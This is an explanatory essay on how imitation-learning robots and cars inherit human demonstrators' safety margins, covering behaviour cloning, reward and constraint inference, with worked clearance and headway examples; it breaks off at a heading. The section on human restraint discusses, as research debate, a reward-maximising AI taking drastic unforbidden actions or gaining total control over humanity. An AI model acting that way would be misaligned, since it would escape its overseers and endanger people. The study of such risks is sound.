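# How imitation learners copy the safety margins of human demonstrators

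## Safety margins and how imitation copies them

Imitation learning trains a machine by showing it what to do. A person steers a robot arm through a task, or drives a car, while sensors record the behaviour. A learning program then fits a rule that reproduces it. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists learning from demonstration and apprenticeship learning among the other names for imitation learning. Engineers use it mostly because, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, demonstrating a task can be easier and safer than programming it, expressing it as a score to maximise, or letting a robot discover it by trial and error. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is hard to write down but easy to show.

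People who demonstrate a task also demonstrate how careful they are. They steer wide of a glass, brake early, and slow down when the camera feed stutters. A machine that imitates recordings of them copies this caution too, whether or not it has the same reasons to be careful.

### What a demonstration records

A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behaviour serves as training data. Many robot demonstrators are operators, who control the robot from a distance or through an input device (teleoperation) while a computer records its motion. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of these recordings that researchers still use. For part of it, six operators of differing skill controlled simulated arms over a remote platform, each giving 50 demonstrations per task. At each time step, the system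 stored the positions of the arm's working end, joints and gripper fingers, the views from an external camera and a wrist camera, and the operator's action, but not the reasons for it.

The program uses the file to learn a policy, a rule that maps what the machine senses to what it does next. The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The simplest version minimises the average squared difference between predicted and recorded actions. Behaviour cloning copies whatever the demonstrator did in the recorded situations, but small errors can carry the machine into situations that no demonstrator visited, where its errors grow.

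Inverse reinforcement learning infers the demonstrator's goals as a reward function (a numerical score for situations and actions) that would explain the observed behaviour, then computes a policy that scores well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* compares this with behavioural cloning, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular junction, and it can fail at junctions the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful anywhere.

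The difference matters a good deal for caution, because the best policy for the demonstrator may not be the best one for a machine with other capabilities. A program that inferred why a person stays 12 cm from an obstacle could let a steadier machine set its own distance. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour), so demonstrations alone cannot determine which one the person had in mind. A related approach, constraint inference, tries to learn from demonstrations which states or actions are forbidden.

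### What goes into a margin

A safety margin is the distance, time, speed reduction or force that a person keeps between their behaviour and the point of harm. The gap between a gripper and a vase is a margin of distance. On the road, the usual margin of time is headway, the time gap between a car and the vehicle ahead. A driver who slows before a blind corner keeps a margin of speed, and so does an operator who moves slowly through the last centimetre before contact. A margin of force is the difference between the force a person applies to an egg and the force that would crack it.

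Safety margins can be measured in distance, time or force, and these measures are not interchangeable. A headway of 2 seconds is 60 metres at 30 metres per second but 20 metres at 10, so a policy that learned the distance from motorway driving would stay much too far back in town. With force, a lighter grip is not always safer, because a cup can slip from a grip that is too gentle as well as break in one that is too hard.

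The required margin is the smallest margin that keeps risk acceptable for the machine that will act. Whatever a demonstrator keeps beyond it is excess caution. A demonstrated margin then has five parts:

demonstrated margin = what the task requires + deliberate extra care + compensation for poor equipment + personal habit + random variation

Demonstrators usually have a reason for deliberate extra care, such as an expensive vase or a child in the room. They also compensate for their equipment, but the reason for that disappears when the controls are gone. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that can move in six ways at once, operated with a joystick that cannot control them all together. The operator has to switch modes to control different axes, so even a competent one produces slow, segmented motion. A program given only the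 motion may be unable to distinguish this from caution.

Habit is what a person does regularly for no reason related to the task, such as always passing on the wide side. Random variation is the scatter from pass to pass caused by inattention or fatigue. Some variation only looks random, and Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, trace differing actions in the same recorded situation to expert styles, equally good choices, or factors missing from the observations. For example, an operator may consistently give a full glass more room than an empty one, but if the camera cannot see the water, the extra room appears in the data as unexplained variation.

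A recording shows the total distance an operator keeps, but not the reasons for it. Suppose the task requires 5 cm and the operator keeps 12. The extra 7 cm might be 5 cm of deliberate care and 2 cm of habit, or it might all be compensation for a delayed camera feed, and the recording would be the same. More data does little to separate these causes. Averaging over 50 passes largely removes random scatter, reducing a standard deviation of 5 cm to an uncertainty of about 0.7 cm in the average. But habit and compensation shift the distance in the same direction every time, so they stay in the average, and a larger dataset only measures the total more precisely.

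### Two operators and an obstacle

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm must clear an obstacle by at least 5 cm. Operator A keeps an average clearance of 12 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Operator B averages 8 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Both contribute the same amount of data, their clearances follow normal distributions (bell curves), and the learner cannot tell from the observations which operator was in control.

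A policy that minimises squared error on the pooled data, and can give only one output for the situation, will choose the mean recorded clearance. For any output *c*, the average squared error equals the variance of the recorded clearances plus (*c* − mean)², and only the second term depends on *c*. The policy therefore keeps 10 cm on every pass, which reproduces 5 cm of excess caution but not B's inconsistency.

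A sampling learner models the whole spread of recorded behaviour and draws a new sample from it each time. Diffusion policies and flow policies are sampling learners that turn random noise into an action. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) describes diffusion policies as a standard design choice for robot manipulation. In the example, an ideal sampling learner also keeps 10 cm on average, but half its passes resemble A's and half resemble B's. The 5 cm line is 3.5 standard deviations below A's average but only 0.6 below B's.

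| | Average clearance | Passes closer than 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 12 cm | 0.02% |
| Operator B | 8 cm | 27% |
| Averaging learner | 10 cm | none |
| Sampling learner | 10 cm | 14% |

Nearly all of the sampling learner's close passes are copies of B's. Deleting failed demonstrations would prevent only some of them. About 5% of B's distribution lies below zero, meaning contact with the obstacle, and a designer would surely delete those passes. But a pass at 2 cm counts as a success and would stay in the data, so the sampling learner trained on the remainder would still come closer than 5 cm about 11% of the time.

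So the same recordings produce a machine that is always overcautious or one that is sometimes reckless, depending on the training method. Other methods would produce different behaviour. For example, Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, mention an earlier technique that concentrates on the most common behaviour in the data. The pooled clearances here have a single peak just under 12 cm, so a learner using that technique would copy almost all of A's caution.

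Averaging seems safe in this example only because both operators pass on the same side. If the obstacle were a thin post, and A passed 12 cm to the left of it and B 8 cm to the right, the average path would run 2 cm to the left of the post, closer than either operator meant to go. Gao and colleagues make the same point with a cup that can be grasped by the handle or the rim, where the average of two good grasps can fail to grasp the cup. In driving, *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy could express conflicting left and right decisions, but could also be inconsistent in complex city navigation without a set route.

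The evidence is mixed on how closely real policies match these two ideal types. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced a policy that represents several alternatives with one that gives a single answer, success fell significantly on the data from six operators, by a relative 58% on one two-armed task. But Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared the two kinds of policy on 28 benchmarks with matched network designs and found a clear advantage for sampling on only a handful of tasks. When they drew many actions from trained flow policies in situations chosen for their ambiguity, the actions in each situation formed a single cluster rather than separate strategies. Averaging 64 samples into one action reduced success on a precise tool-hanging task only from 80% to 76%. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative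 Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, extended the averaging result to larger pretrained robot models. Datres and colleagues likewise detected little variation between strategies in standard simulation benchmarks.

These findings weaken the sampling half of the example, though perhaps not by much. The pooled clearances of A and B also form a single cluster, and the danger lies in its long lower tail. A success rate cannot reveal that tail, because it counts a near miss the same as a wide pass. Zhou and colleagues found that the errors of policies trained on real robot data include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. If clearances follow the same pattern (the study measured actions, not clearances), bell curves understate the number of very close passes. However, Pan and colleagues found that the paths of sampling policies were no more varied than those of averaging ones,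 so 14% is best read as the figure for a learner that reproduces its data perfectly. How the policy runs after training also matters. Gao and colleagues note that ACT, a widely known method, trains with a random variable to capture variation, then fixes that variable at its average when the robot acts.

### Specification or noise

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* frames the designer's problem as the question "What should we learn to imitate?" For margins, answering it means sorting the five parts into specification, which the learner should reproduce, and noise, which it should discount. Noise in this sense need not be random, as when a joystick slows every operator equally.

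Researchers already decide, sometimes without saying so, whether variation between demonstrations is meaningful or noise. Zhou and colleagues note that some work models this variation as a set of alternatives, while other work treats it as a defect and suppresses it. Sagheb and Losey take the second approach and treat each recorded action as the intended action plus an error. They attribute the errors to demanding tasks, inattention, interface delays and differences in skill. Their method can shift a recorded action anywhere within a chosen radius if this makes the overall behaviour simpler and more consistent. They advise a larger radius for novices and a smaller one for experts, and list the choice of radius as one of the method's limitations. The designer who sets the radius is in effect judging how much of the behaviour is noise, and has to base that judgement on information from outside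 the data.

A learner that treats noise in the demonstrations as a requirement becomes less useful. An arm 10 cm wide that keeps 10 cm of clearance on each side needs a 30 cm gap, but with the required margin of 5 cm it could pass through a 20 cm gap. If every car on a road keeps a headway of 2 seconds, at most 1,800 cars an hour can pass a point in one lane. In a test by Li and colleagues, a real arm took 100 seconds to move an object from one place to another under the cloned policy, and 12 seconds under a policy free to improve on the joystick demonstrations. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that a learner that makes no allowance for flawed demonstrations reproduces the flaws, and that even perfect imitation cannot outperform the demonstrator. When the flaw is inconsistency like B's, the copy loses protection as well as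 usefulness.

A learner that mistakes a deliberate part of a demonstration for noise loses protection more directly. Li and colleagues infer a reward that tracks progress toward the goal, which suits their case because the slowness came from the joystick. If an operator had moved slowly because the object was fragile, the same reward would give the robot no incentive to move slowly.

Most of A's 7 cm of excess allows for the unsteadiness of A's hand. A person whose hand position varies with a standard deviation of 2 cm has to aim for about 11.2 cm to stay beyond 5 cm on 999 passes out of 1,000. B would have to aim for more than 20 cm to be as reliable. A robot with a standard deviation of 2 mm could do so by aiming for 5.6 cm, so for that robot most of A's margin is excess. But if a designer subtracts the 7 cm and leaves A's scatter in place, the robot will come closer than 5 cm on about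 half its passes.

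## Why behaviour alone cannot show which caution is intended

Designers need to know why a person kept a safety margin before they can trim it. Suppose a driver stays 3 seconds behind the car ahead, at every speed and in all weather. She may value safety highly and judge the gap correctly. She may want a gap of 2 seconds but underestimate every gap by a third, so that 3 seconds looks like 2 to her. Or she may have picked up the habit from an instructor and never thought about it since. Recordings of her driving would be the same in all three cases. But a self-driving car with accurate sensors should keep 3 seconds if the first explanation is right and 2 if the second is. If the third is right, her driving doesn't show what gap the car should keep.

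Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of recorded behaviour is enough to answer questions such as which caution a person intends without further assumptions about that person.

### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two hidden parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants as scores between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, π, which is the behaviour an observer sees. A planner and a reward are a possible explanation of the person if p(R) = π.

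The proof assumes a learner that knows the environment and already predicts the person perfectly, so watching for longer would teach it nothing. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward. Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. This is true because a planner can ignore its input and always output the observed policy. An observer can therefore attribute any desire to the driver, even a desire to hit the car in front, by assuming that she plans so badly that she stays 3 seconds away every time.

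Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so it does not matter which version the learner finds. Other ambiguities disappear if the learner can watch an optimal person in enough different environments. But watching this driver in town, on a motorway and on ice would not help, because if she sees every gap as a third smaller than it is, she will do so in all three places.

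To show how much this could cost, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Everitt and colleagues. The regret of a policy is the difference between the total reward it can expect and the total that the best policy could expect. Whatever policy π a machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

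Suppose a car chooses once between a short gap and a long one. The driver's true reward is 1 for one gap and −1 for the other, but the car doesn't know which is which. If the car commits to either gap, it may lose 2, the largest possible regret. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1, half the largest possible regret, whichever gap the driver wanted. No other rule has a better worst case.

The bound covers every conceivable reward function, including ones that reward crashing. Any designer would rule those out, and the guaranteed loss would then shrink. But behaviour alone would still not distinguish a driver who wants a 3-second margin from one who wants 2 seconds and misjudges it. For safety margins, this ambiguity matters more than those involving implausible rewards.

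### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They construct three explanations, which they call degenerate, that are simple and fit the data perfectly but are useless.

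| Planner | Reward | What the driver would be like | What a car maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the observed behaviour, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Keeps 3 seconds from habit and wants nothing | Anything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Wants only to act exactly as she does | Keep her gap exactly |
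| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes everything she does and always does it | Anything except keep her gap |

These explanations are simple because each consists of the driver's policy plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because running its planner on its reward has to reproduce that policy. A realistic explanation would also have to specify how far she misjudges distance, and whether rain or darkness makes the error worse. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are more complex than degenerate ones. They point out that people disagree about what is irrational, between cultures and even with their own earlier answers, so an explanation that fits human judgement contains many choices that the behaviour does not determine.

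Even a learner that found the realistic explanation could not tell it from one that reverses both the sign of the reward and the aim of the planner. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and is barely more complex. For a careful driver, it would say that the driver wants to crash but always chooses actions that prevent it.

One weakness of the argument is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. The exclusion rests on intuition, but it seems fair, because designing such a language would require already knowing the true explanation.

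The second row of the table looks a lot like behaviour cloning, so a program designed to infer the driver's goals, guided only by simplicity, could end up copying her driving, including any excess caution.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. Asking the driver what gap she wants is sensible, but her answer is more behaviour, and a designer who uses it still has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Most people would probably accept that assumption for something as concrete as a following gap.

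### What extra assumptions can buy

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated demonstrators moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and any move could slip sideways. One overcautious demonstrator underestimated how reliably its moves would work and made long detours around penalties it was unlikely to hit. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planning, then used it to infer the rewards. They scored the inferred rewards by how much of the maximum true reward a machine could collect by pursuing them.

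Both methods assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. The first also requires knowing what the person wanted in some tasks. It learned the planner from 7,000 of these, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second assumes that the person is close to optimal, so the network starts as a near-optimal planner and is then adjusted. Averaged over 12 simulated demonstrators, the methods scored about 90% and 86%. Without the near-optimal start, the second method scored about 3%, roughly as the mirror-image argument predicts, because nothing then favoured a reward over its opposite.

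Learning the overcautious demonstrator's bias barely improved scores. Both methods scored between 86% and 89%, as did a network that assumed the demonstrator was optimal. An exact planning algorithm, which also made no allowance for the excess caution, scored 99%. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works when the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, since a machine can score well by going there and staying. A high score therefore doesn't show that a program has learned how wide a detour the penalties deserved.

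In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much a program could infer if it was given the person's exact bias. In one simulation, a driver merged into traffic and the program had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. A far-sighted driver merged in much the same way under all four, so the merge revealed almost nothing. A short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. A program given the driver's degree of short-sightedness could use that difference to narrow four equally likely candidates to the equivalent of two. Sensible caution can also be uninformative, because a driver who keeps a safe gap whether or not she is in a hurry reveals little about how much she values her time.

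Chan and colleagues found that, in randomly generated tasks, nearly every bias they tested could, at some strength, make rewards easier to infer than fully rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias modelled on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. This exception matters because loss aversion is a plausible cause of wide safety margins.

These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the program treated a biased person as rational apart from random slips, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better. Knowing that the driver misjudges distance would therefore help, even without knowing by how much. A program that assumed she was rational apart from random slips would mistake her misjudgement for a strong preference for extra space. Because both studies used simulated people,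 their answers could be checked against the true rewards, which is impossible with a real driver.

### How wrong the model of the person can be

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that a learner almost always infers the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong model of a person's behaviour. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but also identified conditions under which the error grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. The biases they constructed are adversarial, and an ordinary driver's misjudgement need not resemble them.

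*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more recent guarantee. If a demonstrator behaves, in every environment considered, as if they had a reward close to their true one, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the expert would. This covers people who are slightly mistaken about the objective. It may well cover the driver who misjudges gaps, since she behaves much like someone who values safety a little more. But a machine could keep her extra second and still do as well as she would, so the guarantee does not help remove it.

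The model of the person also includes what they were able to do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a wrong assumption about a person's options can, at worst, lead a robot to infer the opposite of the true goal. Li and colleagues' joystick operators could not move all of the arm's axes together. A program that assumed they could would conclude that they liked moving slowly.

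Behaviour also depends on what people knew or noticed, which a learner can mistake for what they wanted. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), in a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that if a model omits part of the situation, the learned reward can partly reflect people's beliefs and constraints. If the model omitted worn brakes, for example, a driver who left long gaps because of them would appear to prefer long gaps. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses a driving-like task with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Its standard inverse reinforcement learner assumes that people notice everything, so it accounts for inattention partly by adding a reward for crossing ice. Someone who never saw the ice could then appear to like crossing it.

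People also change while a researcher is recording them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for handling imperfect humans assumed that their behaviour was fixed. If a new operator's clearances shrink over the first week, such a method has to treat early nervousness and later confidence as a single policy.

### Copying the distance or copying the risk

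A designer who knows that an operator's margin allows for an unsteady hand, as most of operator A's excess caution did, still has to choose whether the robot should copy the distance or the risk of contact. Suppose, for example, that people leave a gap of two standard deviations of their placement error. A person with a standard deviation of 3 cm would aim to pass 6 cm from a vase and, if the errors follow a bell curve, would touch it on about 2.3% of passes. A robot with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm would have the same chance of touching the vase at 1 cm.

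Copying the distance and copying the accepted risk are therefore different specifications, and which is more cautious depends on the robot's precision. Copying the distance is more cautious for the precise robot but less cautious for a robot with an error of 4 cm, which would touch the vase on 6.7% of passes, almost three times as often as the person. That robot would need to keep a distance of 8 cm to match the person's risk.

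Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle recover the trade-off that produced the 6 cm. Suppose that each extra centimetre of clearance takes a fixed amount of time and each contact carries a fixed penalty. The person stopped at 6 cm because, at that point, the time needed for a little more clearance would have cancelled out the benefit of the lower risk. A robot with the same trade-off can redo the calculation with its own error.

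| Placement error | Copy the distance | Copy the risk | Copy the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise robot, 0.5 cm | 6 cm, practically no contact | 1 cm, 2.3% | 1.4 cm, 0.3% |
| Person, 3 cm | 6 cm, 2.3% | 6 cm, 2.3% | 6 cm, 2.3% |
| Imprecise robot, 4 cm | 6 cm, 6.7% | 8 cm, 2.3% | 7.4 cm, 3.2% |

The precise robot should run less risk than the person did, because safety costs it less. The imprecise robot should run somewhat more.

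Which of these a program learns depends partly on the features the designer uses to build the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* sets out the standard maximum-entropy method, which adjusts the reward until the modelled behaviour has the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. If clearance in centimetres is a feature, the learned reward can favour wider clearances, and it will do so for any robot, however steady. If contact is the feature, the reward penalises contact, and a steadier robot can pass closer. But contacts are rare. Fifty passes at a 2.3% risk contain about one contact, and if the designer has deleted the failed demonstrations, they contain none, so the data put no upper limit on the penalty.

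One remedy is to record the same operator with several machines and see how the gap changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that even a reward the learner cannot fully determine can transfer to new dynamics if the recorded environments differ in the right way. An operator who leaves 6 cm with a shaky arm and 1 cm with a steady one is probably allowing for error. But Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns if the operator misjudges how steady each arm is.

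People can also misjudge their own precision. If the person in the example believes their error is 3 cm when it is really 2 cm, they intend to accept a 2.3% risk but run a risk of about 0.13%. The precise robot would match the intended risk with a margin of 1 cm and the actual risk with a margin of 1.5 cm. The recordings show how often the person touched the vase, but not how often they expected to.

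Risk per pass may also be the wrong thing to copy. An operator who makes 20 passes a day, each with a 2.3% risk of touching the vase, touches it about once every two days. A robot that makes 1,000 passes a day at the same risk touches it about 23 times a day. To match the operator's daily rate, the precise robot would need a gap of about 1.7 cm. The operator's behaviour doesn't show whether a 2.3% risk per pass was acceptable regardless of the number of passes, or only because there were so few.

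### Human restraint as a reason to imitate

Human caution is arguably the main reason to imitate people at all. A machine that maximises a reward does whatever scores best, including drastic things that its designers never thought to forbid. People seldom behave like that, because they are a little lazy, stop when a result is good enough, and tend to avoid large side effects. A faithful copy would have the same restraint, and nobody would need to work out how much of it came from values and how much from habit.

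In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a strong version of this view as it applies to whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. They argue that no human has gained total control over humanity, so a machine that did would be a very poor imitation of a human. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, which they regard as a fundamentally safe target.

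The main objection, made in the post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, is that human decisions come from planning, so a competent imitator should develop its own planner, which may not quite match the human one. Cohen and Hutter answer a version of this argument that they credit to Krueger. "Achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations may learn the first. This resembles the difficulty with Occam's razor, since human limits are among the complicated details that a simple explanation leaves out. A learner might also discover planning early in training and human restraint only later, so for a time it would plan without that restraint.

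Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to fit all of its data. Nobody in the data behaves like a ruthless optimiser, and an explanation in which people act normally in most situations but optimally in a few would be oddly complicated. If a small change to the model would make it fit better, training will probably make that change. This reply is convincing for restraint that appears in nearly every recording, but weaker for rare kinds of care, such as slowing down when a child stands near the kerb, because a mistake there adds very little to the average error that training reduces.

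Restraint may also depend on circumstances. People are careful in situations they know, but no recording shows how they would act if they had a robot's speed or a thousand copies of themselves. The machine could hand control back to a person in unfamiliar situations, but it would have to recognise that a situation was unfamiliar, and someone would have to be available.

Another objection is that a faithful copy takes a lot of data, because it has to reproduce people's quirks and errors along with their restraint. A developer with a less restrained method may get a capable machine sooner. Leaving out the errors would save effort, but only if the designer already knew which parts of the behaviour were errors.

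Faithful copying also reproduces a person's actions, but not necessarily their consequences. The imprecise robot that keeps the same 6 cm from the vase as a careful person hits it almost three times as often.

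## Inferring limits and risk attitudes from careful behaviour

A program can copy a careful person's behaviour and also use it to infer why care is needed. If someone walks the long way round a patch of floor, the patch may be wet. If an operator slows down at a narrow opening, moving through it probably requires precision. But behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish people's preferences from their mistakes, so any method that draws such conclusions has to assume a reason for the care. If that assumption is wrong, the program can treat a person's habit as a rule.

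### Limits inferred from routes not taken

Constraint inference assumes that if a person passed up a route that looked better, something probably ruled it out. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a likelihood rule. The program already knows the reward for the task, such as a small penalty for each metre walked. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better route. The probability of a route ξ is

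P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is the route's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted routes. Forbidding a route removes it from Z, which makes the remaining routes more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from routes the program expected, without excluding any route the person took.

Suppose a person can cross a room directly in 5 seconds or by a detour in 7, and the reward is minus the time in seconds. The direct route is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely, so the program predicts the detour on only 12% of crossings. Five detours in a row have a probability of about 1 in 42,000 if both routes are open but are certain if only the detour is open, so the program would add a constraint against the direct route. If the program gave time a quarter of the weight, the probability with both routes open would be about 1 in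 130, which is still strong evidence for the constraint. But a single direct crossing would rule the constraint out, because the method requires every demonstration to satisfy it.

A learner that infers limits from demonstrations does not account for why a person took a detour. Someone avoiding a wet floor and someone who has always walked that way produce the same data. A habit may even be more regular than real caution, so the learner is more likely to infer a prohibition from it.

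Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle. The researchers mapped the floor as a grid of one-foot squares and derived the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It did not mark every square the obstacle covered, but its constraints made all of those squares unlikely places to walk. It also selected three spurious constraints.

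The program adds constraints one at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, but could also have added more false constraints. In a simulated grid, fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold produced many false constraints despite an excellent fit to the behaviour, so a close fit is weak evidence that the inferred constraints are real.

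Recording people without the obstacle lets the program account for some habits. If someone drifts left with or without the obstacle, the program can treat the drift as a preference. But people keep a margin around an obstacle only when there is one, so comparing the two sets of recordings cannot separate the clearance they needed from any extra.

When a program infers a clearance limit from demonstrations, the closest pass matters more than the average. Operator A, from the earlier example, averages 12 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, so the closest of 50 passes would be at about 7.5 cm. A program could forbid everything nearer than that, although the task requires only 5 cm. After 1,000 passes, the closest would be at about 5.5 cm. More data helps only because A's clearance varies. If an operator kept exactly 12 cm every time, the program would infer a 12 cm limit however long the recording.

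Operator B, who averages 8 cm of clearance with a standard deviation of 5 cm, would probably hit the obstacle within 50 passes. Even if a designer deleted the collisions, the limit inferred from the remaining passes would forbid almost nothing short of a collision. In pooled data, B's closest pass would set the limit for both operators, so the limit would not reflect A's care.

### Why unseen behaviour starts to look forbidden

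The likelihood rule does not penalise a program for forbidding too much. Every extra prohibition shrinks Z and makes the demonstrations more probable. Scobee and Sastry point out that a program free to choose any set of constraints would forbid every action the person did not demonstrate. Stopping early or choosing from a short list of plausible constraints limits this, but adding prohibitions still raises the likelihood.

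*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes constraint learning as a game between two players. One seeks a high-reward policy within the current constraint, and the other picks the constraint that penalises this policy most relative to the expert. Common training methods encourage the first player to try a wide range of behaviour, so the second gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit, including safe ones.

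To avoid inferring constraints that are too strict, Kim and colleagues use several tasks with different rewards and the same constraint. A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning dishes. A person making toast may never go near the sink, so a program that saw only that task might forbid the sink. Seeing a person use the sink to clean dishes shows that it is allowed. In simulated control tasks, this method identified constraints that would be hard to learn from one task.

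Identifying a constraint exactly takes a wide variety of expert policies. It is provably possible with as many distinct policies as there are combinations of state and action, provided the constraint restricts each expert. On the 9-by-9 grid that Scobee and Sastry used, with eight possible moves, that would be 648 policies. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems. They prove instead that, after enough training, one of the learned constraints yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe.

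Recording a person doing several tasks does not help a learner tell a real limit from a habit the person keeps in all of them. If a cook always stays 20 cm away from a shelf of glasses, every task supports a 20 cm limit. Recording other cooks might help more, since one who safely reached closer would rule that limit out. But a careless cook who reached closer and happened not to break anything could also lead the learner to reject the limit, even if it was needed.

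Lindner and colleagues accept the conservative result in another method. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the machine use only mixtures of the demonstrated routes. It has the advantage of not requiring the demonstrator's reward, but the machine keeps any excess caution the routes shared and may do badly on a new task.

### What safe demonstrations can prove

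*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) examines how much a set of safe demonstrations can reveal. It assumes that each demonstrator took the most efficient safe route, or nearly so, and that any more efficient route must therefore break an unknown rule. The program samples more efficient routes that the robot could physically follow, labels them unsafe, and looks for a forbidden region that fits both these routes and the demonstrations.

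In one example, a grid of 25 squares allows about 33.5 million possible forbidden regions. Four demonstrations alone reduce these to 256, and adding the more efficient routes reduces them to 3. The remaining uncertainty is about two squares, and no further task could settle it, because every more efficient route passes through both or neither.

Demonstrations also can't prove that points deep inside a forbidden region are unsafe. If a robot moves at most 2 cm between recorded positions, they can prove a point unsafe only if it lies within 2 cm of the region's edge. A route that goes deeper crosses several suspect points, and nothing shows which of them made the route unsafe. Some demonstrations don't prove any point unsafe. For example, if the demonstrator is minimizing distance, a straight path has no shorter alternative to rule out.

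A safety margin depends on where the edge is. The program places the edge correctly only if the demonstrator went as near to it as the rules allowed. If the demonstrator was more cautious than that, the program places the edge too far out.

Chou and colleagues made some allowance for this when they tested the method on people steering a simulated car round a box and between trees. They treated routes that cost less than 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe, and reduced the assumed probability of danger steadily to zero between 90% and 100%. The learned region had a larger error than in any of their other experiments, which they expected with imperfect demonstrations. Their allowance covers drivers whose routes cost up to about 11% more than necessary. If a driver habitually took a route that cost 12 when one costing 10 was safe, the program would treat the 10 route as certainly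 unsafe, because it falls below the cutoff of 10.8 (90% of 12).

Many constraints usually fit the same demonstrations, and a robot that tries to satisfy all of them may be unable to move. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, give the example of an arm in a cluttered home, where the space that is certainly safe can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces. Their method assigns a probability to each possible constraint and plans a route with a chosen probability of being safe. As the robot moves and senses more of its surroundings, it revises the probabilities. In tests on a seven-jointed arm and a quadrotor drone, the method was safer and more efficient than those they compared it with.

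A robot that gathers its own evidence could discover that some of a person's clearance was unnecessary, but the method can prevent this. It assigns zero probability to constraints under which the demonstrations would have been wasteful by more than a small tolerance. If the person was overcautious by more than that, the true constraint is one of these, and nothing the robot senses can raise its probability above zero.

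### Trading caution against reward

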